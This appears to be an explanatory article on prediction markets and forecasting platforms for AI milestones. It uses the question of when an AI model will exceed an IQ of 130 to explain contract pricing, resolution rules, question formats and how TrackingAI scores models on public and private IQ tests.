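# Prediction markets on AI milestones: the example of genius-level IQ

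## What a prediction market on an AI milestone is

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so people can read the price as a probability. They bet on elections, football, and milestones in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning whether or when an AI system will reach a stated capability. One such question is when a model will reach a genius-level IQ. According to the 2026 essay *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, that often means a score above 130, which about one person in 40 has.

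The IQ question has more than one defensible answer, because the date when AI reaches genius level differs by more than a year from one test to another. OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 in April 2025 on the Mensa Norway test, a public online puzzle test, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. But the puzzles may have been in o3's training data. TrackingAI, the site that publishes the scores, also gives models an offline test of questions it keeps private.

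### The contract and its price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI model scores above 130 on a named test by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. It trades at 30 cents. Buying it is a fair bet if the chance is exactly 30%, and a good one if the chance is higher. Someone who thinks the chance is lower can buy the opposite contract, a "No", for about 70 cents. The price settles at 30 cents when the traders who think 30% is too low and those who think it is too high have, for the moment, no more trades they want to make with each other. Readers therefore treat the price as the traders' joint estimate of the chance.

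To a trader who believes the chance is 40%, each Yes contract is worth 40 cents on average and costs 30 cents, so the expected gain is 10 cents. In general, a trader who believes the probability is q and pays a price p expects to gain q − p per contract. A hundred contracts cost $30 and bring a profit of $70 if a model passes or a loss of $30 if none does. The expected gain is therefore 0.4 × $70 − 0.6 × $30 = $10, even though the trader thinks a loss is more likely than a profit.

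Buying raises the price. Only so many contracts are for sale at 30 cents, and once the trader has bought those, the next sellers want 31 cents, then 33. The expected gain on each contract shrinks as the price rises, and reaches zero at 40 cents. A trader with plenty of money and no fear of losing it would keep buying until the price got there. Most traders stop earlier, and others who still think the probability is 30% sell to them on the way up, so the price usually settles between 30 and 40 cents, closer to the estimate of the side with more money and confidence. Fees and long waits for the payout can also keep the price away from the real probability.

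Traders in a prediction market bet against each other rather than against a bookmaker who sets the odds, and the site only matches them, much as a stock exchange does (Roberts, 2025, *Investors are betting big on 'prediction markets' Kalshi and Polymarket*). They can also sell before the outcome is known. In Roberts' example, a contract on a favoured election candidate costs 80 cents and falls to 40 cents after a scandal, and the holder can either sell at a loss or wait for the vote. This kind of betting is old, and Roberts puts the bets on the 1916 American presidential election at nearly $211 million.

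### Four venues, one of which is not a market

Four sites supply most of the numbers that people quote about AI milestones: Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus.

Kalshi and Polymarket take bets in real money and choose which questions to list. Kalshi is an American exchange overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures trading. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and its main exchange is offshore, outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. It also has a smaller American exchange, which the CFTC regulates and which dropped its waiting list in May 2026, according to The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026).

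Manifold's users write the questions and bet with mana, a play currency with no cash value, so the site suits narrow technical bets that would never attract enough cash elsewhere. *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025) is a typical Manifold question. A user picked GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, wrote out the conditions for a win, and let other users trade on the year.

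Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market. People submit their own probabilities or ranges of dates, and the site combines them into a figure called the Community Prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes this figure as drawing on all the site's forecasters. Nobody buys or sells anything, so there is no price, but journalists and bloggers often quote the Community Prediction beside market prices as though the two were the same kind of thing. Metaculus scores its forecasters, but those who are badly wrong lose no money.

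Metaculus has two versions of the IQ question. *When will an AI achieve a 98th percentile score or higher* (2020) is about a Mensa admission test. In July 2025, it had 105 forecasters and a median date of 26 January 2026, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2024 to January 2028. *When will the first AI model exceed 130 IQ* (2025) requires a test that is not in the model's training data. In autumn 2025, its estimate was 2 April 2026, based on ten forecasters. The middle half of that forecast ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to a list of related questions on a Metaculus page by the user isinlor (2020).

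The 98th percentile and an IQ of 130 are nearly the same threshold, and the two medians are only about two months apart. But the medians don't show how much the forecasts differ. The spread is three years for the Mensa wording and ten months for the other, and the older question also had a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought an existing model would pass a real Mensa test if someone gave it one, or they may not have looked at the question for a while.

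Probabilities from different venues can also look comparable when they are for different events. The news site The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system as smart as a person, in the following year. Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI would arrive before or after 2036. The real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket depend on what one company announces, while the Manifold question depends on whether AGI exists. A company could announce AGI that nobody else recognises, or build it without announcing it, so both estimates could be right even if neither is much of a guide to the other.

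### Resolution and calibration

Resolution is the official decision on how a question turned out, and it settles all the bets even when it is wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The New York Times published a figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the earlier figure, and the traders who had bet on the correct number lost.

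Resolution criteria are the written rules that say what counts as Yes, by what date and according to which source. When American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president in January 2026, traders who had bet on an invasion thought they had won. But Polymarket's criteria defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over some part of the country, and the market resolved No. Alexander thinks most such disputes are honest cases of ambiguous rules, since nobody writing rules can foresee every situation. In the IQ question, the criterion "for a test not in the training data set" sounds precise, but it is unclear who outside an AI company could check it.

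Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If prices are well calibrated, about 70 of every hundred contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out. A single result shows very little about calibration. In December 2021, a Kalshi contract on German COVID cases stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. Events at 3% should happen about three times in a hundred, so only a long run of such contracts can show whether the 3% was a mistake. It takes roughly a hundred resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time, because luck alone moves the count by four or five either way. AI milestones come along slowly, so this standard is hard to meet.

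### The case for the numbers, and the doubt about who uses them

The case for prediction markets goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered knowledge better than any central planner can. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars signed a statement that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) retells this history and examines what became of that promise.

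Much of the case for prediction markets is that they reward accuracy. Traders who are wrong about AI lose money to those who are right, while pundits can be wrong without losing any. This gives informed people a reason to trade and uninformed people a reason to stay away, though sports trading volumes suggest that many uninformed people trade anyway. Kalshi's co-founder Tarek Mansour told Roberts, "When people have real money on the line, they don't lie." Mansour has an exchange to promote, and real money alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to Asterisk's essay, heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that ran for 90 days or more.

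Prices also update constantly. When the Strait of Hormuz closed during the 2026 Iran war, the forecast chance of an American recession that year rose from about 25% to about 35%, and anyone could see the change. A survey of experts doesn't capture changes of opinion after it closes. Forecasting platforms do update, but only as fast as their members return to revise their forecasts. In a December 2024 snapshot, the Metaculus median for the Mensa question was 3 December 2025, and by the following July it had slipped by less than two months.

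A prediction market also conveniently gives the public a single number. Alexander's example is the January 2026 protests in Iran, which were hard to judge from abroad. A market price of 20% on the Supreme Leader losing power by the end of the month gave people at least a rough sense of how serious the protests were. AI seems a good subject for such markets because informed people disagree about it so widely, and Asterisk's essay names the timing of AI milestones as something on which markets could produce information that nobody else has.

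It is much less clear whether anyone acts on the numbers. Alexander had predicted that large, lightly regulated markets on world events would revolutionise society. By January 2026 they existed, but Alexander wrote, "I don't feel revolutionized." Alexander offers several possible explanations. News reports on the Iranian protests mostly left out the market price. Perhaps few officials would change a plan because a probability was 40% rather than 20%. Or the platforms may have the wrong questions. Alexander's list of important ones begins with whether the AI bubble will pop and whether scaling (building ever larger models) will lead to AGI. Such questions can run for years, are hard to resolve, and can earn a platform less than a football match.

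Asterisk's essay reaches a similar conclusion more systematically. Its writer went through about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, discarded those on sports, crypto prices and celebrity gossip, and ended with 6,797 that might inform somebody's decision. Demand for markets on geopolitical risk was clear, and energy traders and shipping companies were the obvious users during the Iran war. For AI, the essay finds plausible demand but poor supply. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI model end too soon to guide a purchase or a law, and they are settled using Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

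The writer now runs FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, and closes by forecasting that people will soon prefer to ask a chatbot, so some of the pessimism about markets serves the writer's business interests. But one piece of the evidence goes against those interests. The writer was once chief technology officer of Metaculus and concedes that its thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years have had minimal effect on institutions. If that is right, better accuracy alone will not attract readers.

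There is some evidence of an audience for prediction market odds. *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 likely American voters for the investment firm Paradigm, which is an investor in Kalshi. Over a third said they used prediction markets in some way, and 19% had looked at the odds without betting. People who look up the odds don't necessarily change their plans because of them.

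### How large the industry is, and how little of it is AI

Trading on prediction markets has grown very fast. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from below $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Radde's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) put July's volume at $53 billion. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) cites the venture firm a16z crypto's report of a record $123.6 billion across the industry in October.

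These are notional figures, which count every contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever it cost. A thousand long shots at 3 cents each add $1,000 to the total, although the buyer paid $30. In cash paid, a16z's October figure is $22.7 billion, or about 18 cents per contract. Parlays, which combine several bets and win only if all of them come true, tend to be cheap and probably explain much of the gap. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts them at about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion that Kalshi traded in the third quarter.

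According to Pew, sports, politics and cryptocurrency accounted for about nine-tenths of the volume on both exchanges between July 2024 and April 2026. The rest includes AI, the weather and bets on which words a public figure will say. Asterisk's essay, with data up to March 2026, found dozens of markets on which laboratory would have the top model, worth $25 million in total. The American midterm elections drew $2.7 billion, more than a hundred times as much (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). The World Cup final drew about $1.9 billion on Kalshi alone.

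The $25 million excludes other kinds of AI bet, so the total is higher. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on the release of a single OpenAI model. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records that Polymarket's question on whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 attracted about $1 million from 929 traders. That is far more than the recent median of $42,000 for the markets that Asterisk's essay classed as potentially useful. The Metaculus question on an IQ above 130 involved no money, and its estimate on 2 April 2026 was based on the opinions of ten people.

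## How milestone questions are structured

Metaculus can ask when a model will exceed an IQ of 130 because its forecasters submit whole ranges of dates. An exchange instead has to divide the milestone into contracts that either pay or don't, and it can do this in more than one way. The same belief about AI can therefore appear as a price of 12 cents on one site and a date of June 2028 on another, so it helps to know how to convert between them.

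### Yes or no by a deadline

The simplest milestone question has a threshold and a deadline. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes several of these, such as whether the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, will reach 80% by the end of 2026. The record was 18.8% in December 2025. By June, traders put the chance at 98.9%.

A contract that pays out if a milestone is reached by a set date is easy to understand and usually easy to settle, but its outcome gives very little information about when the milestone is reached. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* offered a contract that paid $1 if any model scored at least 1500 on the Arena leaderboard before 1 January 2026. In December 2025 it cost 12 cents. No model reached that score in time, but one did on 26 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). Traders who bet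 on No would have earned the same if the milestone had taken another ten years.

A deadline contract also loses value while nothing happens. Suppose that in January traders give a milestone a 30% chance of arriving within the year, and think the risk is the same every month. The chance that it won't arrive that year is 70%, so the chance that it won't arrive in a given half of the year is the square root of 0.7, or about 84%. If it hasn't arrived by July, the contract should trade at about 16 cents. Someone who saw the price nearly halve might conclude that AI progress had disappointed, even though the traders hadn't changed their minds about its speed.

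### Dates, medians and quartiles

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the date of the first AI system that could pass four set tests, including a typed conversation and an Atari game. In June 2026, the median forecast from about 1,700 forecasters was 23 June 2028, with quartiles of 11 November 2026 and March 2032.

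The combined forecast gave the system a 25% chance of arriving by 11 November 2026, a 50% chance by 23 June 2028 and a 75% chance by March 2032. The chance by any other day can be estimated from the known dates on either side of it. The end of 2027 falls between the lower quartile and the median, so the chance by then must be between 25% and 50%. If the probability is spread evenly over the 590 days between those two dates, the first 415 days add about 18 percentage points (415/590 of 25), which gives 43%. The spread is rarely quite even, but the range of 25% to 50% holds either way.

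This conversion makes it possible to compare a date question with a yes-or-no one. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* covered the same milestone but also required industry experts to agree. It stood at 29% in March 2025. The Metaculus forecast that June had a lower quartile of 20 November 2025 and a median of 7 February 2027, which implies a probability of about 27% by the end of 2025. The two figures are three months apart, so the match may be partly luck, but without the conversion, 29% and February 2027 would have looked like a disagreement.

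The median doesn't show how late the milestone might arrive. In June 2026, the lower quartile was 19 months before the median and the upper quartile was nearly four years after it. A quarter of the probability was on dates after March 2032, and the median would have been the same if that entire quarter had been on the year 2100. In August 2025, Metaculus had 2.3% of the probability on dates after 2200, the latest date the question covers. That 2.3% barely affects the median, but it would add at least four years to an average date, since 2.3% of the 173 years between 2027 and 2200 is about four. Anyone planning for a late arrival, or for none, needs at least the upper quartile.

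Some surveys split the question in two to account for the possibility that a milestone never happens. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* first gave the probability that a milestone would happen at all and then the year, assuming that it did. For AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 80% and 2047. Since 2047 is the year with even odds only if the milestone happens, the overall chance by then is half of 80%, or 40%, and the date with even odds overall is later.

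The median date also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If F(t) is the chance that the milestone arrives by date t, and date s passes without it, the chance of arrival by t becomes (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)). The June 2026 figures gave a 25% chance of arrival by 11 November 2026 and a 50% chance by June 2028. Someone who reached 11 November without seeing the milestone, and had learned nothing else, should have cut the chance of arrival by June 2028 from 50% to 0.25/0.75, or one third.

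Between June 2025 and June 2026, the median moved from February 2027 to June 2028, more than sixteen months later, even though forecasters had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic about the pace of AI. About 37% of the June 2025 forecast was on dates that had passed by June 2026. Removing that share and scaling up the rest in proportion puts the median around the start of 2029, half a year later than the actual June 2026 median. Later in 2026, the median moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, according to a list on isinlor's Metaculus page.

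The correction is rough because some forecasters don't revise their forecasts for months. A few may also have deliberately left probability on past dates, since the date that counts is the day a system was first publicly described, even if the ruling that it qualified comes years later.

### Year brackets

An exchange or a play-money site can approximate a date question by selling one contract for each year. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 85% or higher* does this for SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions on which nine people averaged 83.7%. The contracts have labels from "Before 2026" to "Before 2033". Only the earliest contract that fits can win, so "Before 2028" means "in 2027".

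Exactly one bracket can win, so the prices should add up to about 100%. In March 2026 they added up to 99%, but they contained almost no information. Six of the eight brackets were at 12%, and the other two were at 13% and 14%. "Before 2026" was among those at 12%, although 2025 was over and the best score was still below 80%. The market had four traders. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6%, according to a guide from Tabbit, and that score puts the milestone in the 2026 bracket. SimpleBench has since crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in its slogan about human reasoning.

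The labels may have made things worse, because a trader who reads "Before 2028" literally will think that it includes 2026 and 2027 and will expect prices to rise from each bracket to the next. The rules also have a gap. The listed brackets stop at the end of 2032, but the market is void only if no model reaches 85% by the end of 2033. If a model first reached 85% during 2033, no bracket would pay out.

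Another bracket market on Manifold, on a score of 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, looks more sensible. Eight traders had put 82% on 2026 and 7% on 2027. For 95% on PhysBench, a test of physical reasoning from images and video, the eight two-year brackets added up to 232%. At those prices, one No share in every bracket would have cost 5.68 mana in total, and at least seven would have paid 1 mana each unless the market was voided. With real money, somebody would probably have taken that profit, and the prices would have fallen until it was gone.

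### Threshold ladders

In a threshold ladder, the contracts share a deadline but each has a different score. Kalshi sold contracts on the highest score any model would reach on the Arena leaderboard before 1 July 2026. In early June, Solflare's *AI capability growth before July?* showed a 99% chance of a score of at least 1500, an 87% chance of at least 1525 and a 67% chance of at least 1550. A model that leads another by 25 points on Arena wins about 54% of their head-to-head comparisons.

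Subtracting each price from the one before it gives the probability of the band between their thresholds. The chance of at least 1525 but less than 1550 is 87% − 67% = 20%. The same subtraction works for the prices of 28 March, when PredictMarketCap listed the three contracts at 99%, 62% and 25%.

| Highest score before 1 July 2026 | 28 March | Early June |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1500 | 1% | 1% |
| 1500 to 1524 | 37% | 12% |
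| 1525 to 1549 | 37% | 20% |
| 1550 or more | 25% | 67% |

The even-odds score was around 1533 in March and above 1550 by June. The March ladder went higher, with 16% for at least 1575 and 9% for at least 1600, so traders gave a 9% chance to scores from 1550 to 1574 and 7% to scores from 1575 to 1599. The June ladder stopped at 1550, so it shows only the total probability above that score, not how traders spread it across higher scores.

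The 1500 contract was certain to pay because a model had already reached that score on 26 March. The 1% in the top row remained only because traders had little reason to tie up 99 cents for months to earn one cent. The June prices look high beside the top text score of 1510 that the newsletter writer Doroshenko listed on 11 June, but Kalshi's figures can differ from the ones people usually quote. Its rules use the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

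On a ladder of thresholds, Yes on a higher threshold should never cost more than Yes on a lower one, because a model that reaches 1550 has also reached 1525. Suppose Yes on 1525 cost only 60 cents while Yes on 1550 stayed at 67 cents. A trader could buy Yes on 1525 for 60 cents and No on 1550 for 33 cents, paying 93 cents for the pair. The No would pay $1 if the top score ended below 1525, the Yes would pay $1 if it ended at 1550 or above, and both would pay if it ended in between. The trader would therefore make at least 7 cents before fees.

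Deadlines work the same way. Anything that happens before January also happens before July, so a threshold can never be more likely to be reached before the earlier deadline than before the later one. When the contract on 1500 before January cost 12 cents, the contract on 1500 before July had to be worth at least 12 cents.

Forecasts from people who aren't trading can be less consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the end of 2026, the median answer was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute also asked when the figure would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so the public either expected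 that growth to take over ten years or hadn't connected the two questions. The two questions give very different impressions of how much the groups disagreed.

### Which company leads

Many AI contracts have no threshold. On Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1530 Overall Arena Score by June 30*, a list of related markets priced Anthropic at 91 cents and OpenAI at 8 cents to have the best AI model at the end of April 2026, which left about one cent for everyone else.

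These prices reflect only how companies rank against each other. A contract on Anthropic would pay the same whether Anthropic won because it had released something remarkable or because its rivals had released nothing. The prices are useful to someone choosing a supplier, but they are almost no help in forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular thing.

Kalshi has tried hybrids that recover some of the missing information. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* adds a threshold to the race. In November 2024, Kalshi also filed terms with the CFTC for contracts on the rating gap between the best OpenAI model and the best Google model. A series of these contracts at different gap sizes would show whether traders expected a narrow or wide lead, but not how good either model was.

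### Several conditions at once

The question on weakly general AI joins four tests with "and". According to the text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system has to be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was meant for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation;
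- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

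The system must also be "unified", not four specialised programs joined together. For example, it should be able to explain its SAT answers. A credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote.

When a question joins its conditions with "and", it can't resolve "yes" until the last one is met. If it requires four tests, it stays open even if an AI system passed three of them years ago. Requiring every condition also lowers the probability. If each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some date, and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure is probably higher. Depending on how the conditions are related, it could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

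People disagree about which condition will be met last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test, because it is the only condition with an opponent, a judge trying to catch the machine out. On Manifold, a trader who put 500 mana on No for 2025 cited the Atari game and the "unified" rule. In March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) relayed a claim from the business professor Ethan Mollick that only the Atari game was left, since GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT. But those are three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet every condition. The SAT condition may also be harder than it seems, because a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams.

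Metaculus has separate date questions on similar tests, including the Turing test. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, a far tighter limit than 100 hours. In November 2025, its estimate was 29 April 2026. A list on *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) gave a median of 10 May 2029 for a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges.

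That was in October 2025, when the median for weakly general AI, which includes a Turing test, was earlier, at 17 October 2027. This order would be impossible if the two Turing tests were equally hard, because a milestone can't arrive before one of its requirements is met. Forecasters may have expected an easier test to satisfy the Loebner condition, or the 175 people who answered one question may have had different views from the 1,700 who answered the other. Either way, a good part of the forecast depends on how strictly someone will interpret a sentence written in 2020.

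"Or" works the other way round, and the fastest condition decides. Under the rules of "Nothing Ever Happens: AI Edition" on Polymarket, the market resolved No if any one of five things happened between 19 September and 31 December 2025:

- Artificial Intelligence became TIME's Person of the Year;
- GPT-5 scored above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge;
- an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
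- an AI model scored at least 90% on FrontierMath;
- an AI scored at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

One market resolved Yes unless a specified event happened, so people who bought Yes were betting that it wouldn't. If the evidence was unclear, the market would stay open for another month and then resolve Yes by default. It drew 1,278 traders and $211,000 in volume, and the last trades were at 99.9 cents for Yes.

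When a question lists five unlikely events, the chance that at least one happens is much higher than the chance of any single one. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Olympiad takes place in July, outside the window, so there were closer to four events. Three of those were benchmark scores that a single surprising model might have reached together, which lowers the combined chance. A price of 0.1 cents for No still caps the chance of each event on the list at about 0.1%. A price of 20 cents would have been much harder to interpret, because it would not have shown whether traders were worried about a breakthrough in mathematics or a magazine cover.

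### The genius-IQ question in each form

The IQ bet could take any of these forms. The versions below use TrackingAI's offline test, and the joined ones also use the Mensa Norway test.

| Form | Wording | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no by a deadline | Will any model score above 130 on the offline test by 31 December? | One probability, for one test and one day |
| Date | When will a model first score above 130 on the offline test? | The range of plausible dates, including a late tail |
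| Year brackets | In which year will it first happen? | The same range in coarser steps, if enough people trade |
| Threshold ladder | Will the top offline score by 31 December be above 120, 130, 140? | Whether traders expect a near miss or an easy pass |
| Which company leads | Whose model will have the top offline score on 31 December? | The order of the companies, and nothing about 130 |
| "And" | Will a model score above 130 on both tests by 31 December? | The chance of passing the harder test as well |
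| "Or" | Will a model score above 130 on either test by 31 December? | The chance of passing at least the easier test |

The two Metaculus questions on IQ are date questions, which is the best form for showing uncertainty about timing. But each depends on a single description of a test, so neither can show how much the choice of test matters.

A pair of contracts could show how much the answer depends on the choice of test. The "or" contract would pay out if a model passed either the Mensa Norway test or the offline test, and the "and" contract only if one model passed both. OpenAI's o3 would have settled the "or" contract in April 2025 by scoring 136 on Mensa Norway, while the "and" contract would have stayed open until a model passed the offline test too. Before either contract settles, the "or" price minus the "and" price is the chance that by the deadline at least one model has passed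 one of the tests but none has passed both. If "or" cost 95 cents and "and" cost 40, traders would be giving a 55% chance that whether AI had reached genius level would depend on the test used.

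## What an IQ score means when an AI model takes the test

The "and" and "or" contracts use a threshold of 130 for both tests, but 130 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing on each. An IQ score is a rank among people, so it depends on which people took the test and under what conditions, and AI models take it under rather different conditions.

### From right answers to an IQ

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces the term IQ to the psychologist William Stern, who in 1912 divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had a quotient of 1.2, or 120 once multiplied by 100. The ratio doesn't work for adults, since nobody expects a 60-year-old to reason twice as well as a 30-year-old, so modern tests use a ranking instead.

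To make the ranking, a test's publisher gives the test to a sample of people who represent the population, counts each person's right answers (the raw score), and works out what share of the sample falls below each raw score. Psychologists call this norming. The last step places each share on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of people who scored lower, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. If 84% of the sample got fewer than 24 questions right, a score of 24 is one standard deviation above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 115. The same score would correspond to a lower IQ if the sample had been better at puzzles.

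To go from an IQ back to a rank, take z = (IQ − 100)/15 and look up z on the normal curve.

| IQ | z | Percentile | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.0 | 84.1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2.0 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 99.2 | about 1 in 120 |
| 145 | 3.0 | 99.87 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4.0 | 99.997 | about 1 in 32,000 |

Mensa admits the top 2%, according to Mensa Norway's *IQ testing*. The 98th percentile is about 130.8, so a score of 130 just misses the cutoff. The top 1% starts at about 135. More than 2% of people score 130 or above, so any press report that calls 130 the top 1% is wrong. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) correctly put a model with a score of 136 above 99% of people. CryptoSlate had given 98% for the same score, which is a little low.

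The meaning of an IQ score also depends on the scale's standard deviation. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* gives Mensa's cut-off as 133, the 98th percentile on a scale with a standard deviation of 16, which some older tests used. On that scale, about one person in 33 scores above 130. A question about "an IQ above 130" should therefore name the scale as well as the test.

"Genius" has no agreed cut-off. Voronoi's popular chart *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) applies the word to scores above 130, while ETtoday describes 130 only as the high-IQ range. If a question writer set the cut-off at 140, the model would need a score that about one person in 260 reaches.

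### How TrackingAI tests a model

Maxim Lott runs TrackingAI, which quizzes AI models every day. Along with an IQ test, the site has a political compass test and tracks political bias in chatbots.

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, the public half of TrackingAI's IQ testing, has 35 visual puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the test taker chooses the shape that completes the pattern from six options. Each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers lose no points, so it makes sense to guess. The test gives an IQ between 85 and 145.

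Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge* is a version of the same test "for entertainment purposes only", and its scores don't qualify anyone for Mensa. The older Metaculus question is about a Mensa admission test, so it requires a different test from the one in the headlines.

In early 2024, Lott gave models picture puzzles, and they failed. But GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) describes how Lott rewrote all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw them. GPT-4 then averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85.

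Mensa Norway doesn't give scores below 85, which takes 13 right answers. Lott noticed that each question near that end of the scale was worth about three IQ points, and used the same rate to estimate lower scores. Random guessing gets 35/6, or about 5.8, questions right on average, which is 7.2 fewer than 13 and gives an IQ of about 63.5. A program with that score may only have picked letters at random, whereas a person with an IQ of 63.5 can read patterns to some extent. Lott also published the raw scores and compared each model with a million simulated guessers. For weak models, those figures are easier to interpret than the IQ.

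The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 got 25 questions right in September 2024, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI put its IQ at 120. If 35 right answers earn the maximum score of 145, each right answer beyond 25 adds about 2.5 IQ points, and a score of 130 requires about 29 right answers.

By April 2025, TrackingAI was averaging each model's seven most recent attempts. CryptoSlate complained that the site did not publish any measure of the spread between attempts or disclose how it converted raw scores. A moving average can also change after news outlets report it. o3's score was 136 in April but 135 on Voronoi's chart in June. That change made no difference to a bet on a threshold of 130, but it could decide a bet on a threshold closer to the model's score.

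Averaging seven attempts at the same 35 puzzles removes some of the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in which puzzles are on the test. A model that can solve 29 out of every 35 puzzles of this kind would typically solve about two more or two fewer on a fresh set of 35, a difference of five or six IQ points. Two equally good models could easily get reported scores of 133 and 127, although a bet on reaching 130 would pay out only for the first.

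Putting a puzzle into words also does part of the solver's work, because whoever writes the description has already picked out the shapes and positions that matter. But people may find puzzles harder without a picture. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) cites average human accuracy of 81% on a set of picture matrices, whereas its nine volunteers got about 44% right on matrices made of letters and other characters. The two sets contained different puzzles, so the format may not explain the whole drop. Models did better with text than with images.

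Mensa Norway's scale is for people who see the test puzzles as pictures, so it doesn't strictly apply to a model that reads descriptions of them. Scores in the two formats used to differ widely. OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 with words and 86 with pictures, according to CryptoSlate. In July 2026, ETtoday reported the same offline score for GPT-5.6 with and without vision, so this objection now matters much less for the best models.

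### Public puzzles and private ones

Contamination is a serious risk for a short public test. If the Mensa Norway puzzles were in a model's training data, the model could answer all of them by memorizing only 35 letters, one for each answer.

Memorising the answers also changes what the score measures. *Nonhuman Intelligence*, Cremieux's reply to Lott, cites a study by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad in which students took a medical college admission exam twice. The first scores correlated with intelligence and predicted the students' grades over three years. The retest scores correlated much more with memory and didn't predict the grades. If a model has memorised the answers, its score of 136 may be just as poor a guide to what else it can do.

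TrackingAI's offline test, which has 100 questions according to CryptoSlate, is meant to solve this problem. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes it as equivalent in difficulty to Mensa Norway's test, while CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls it harder.

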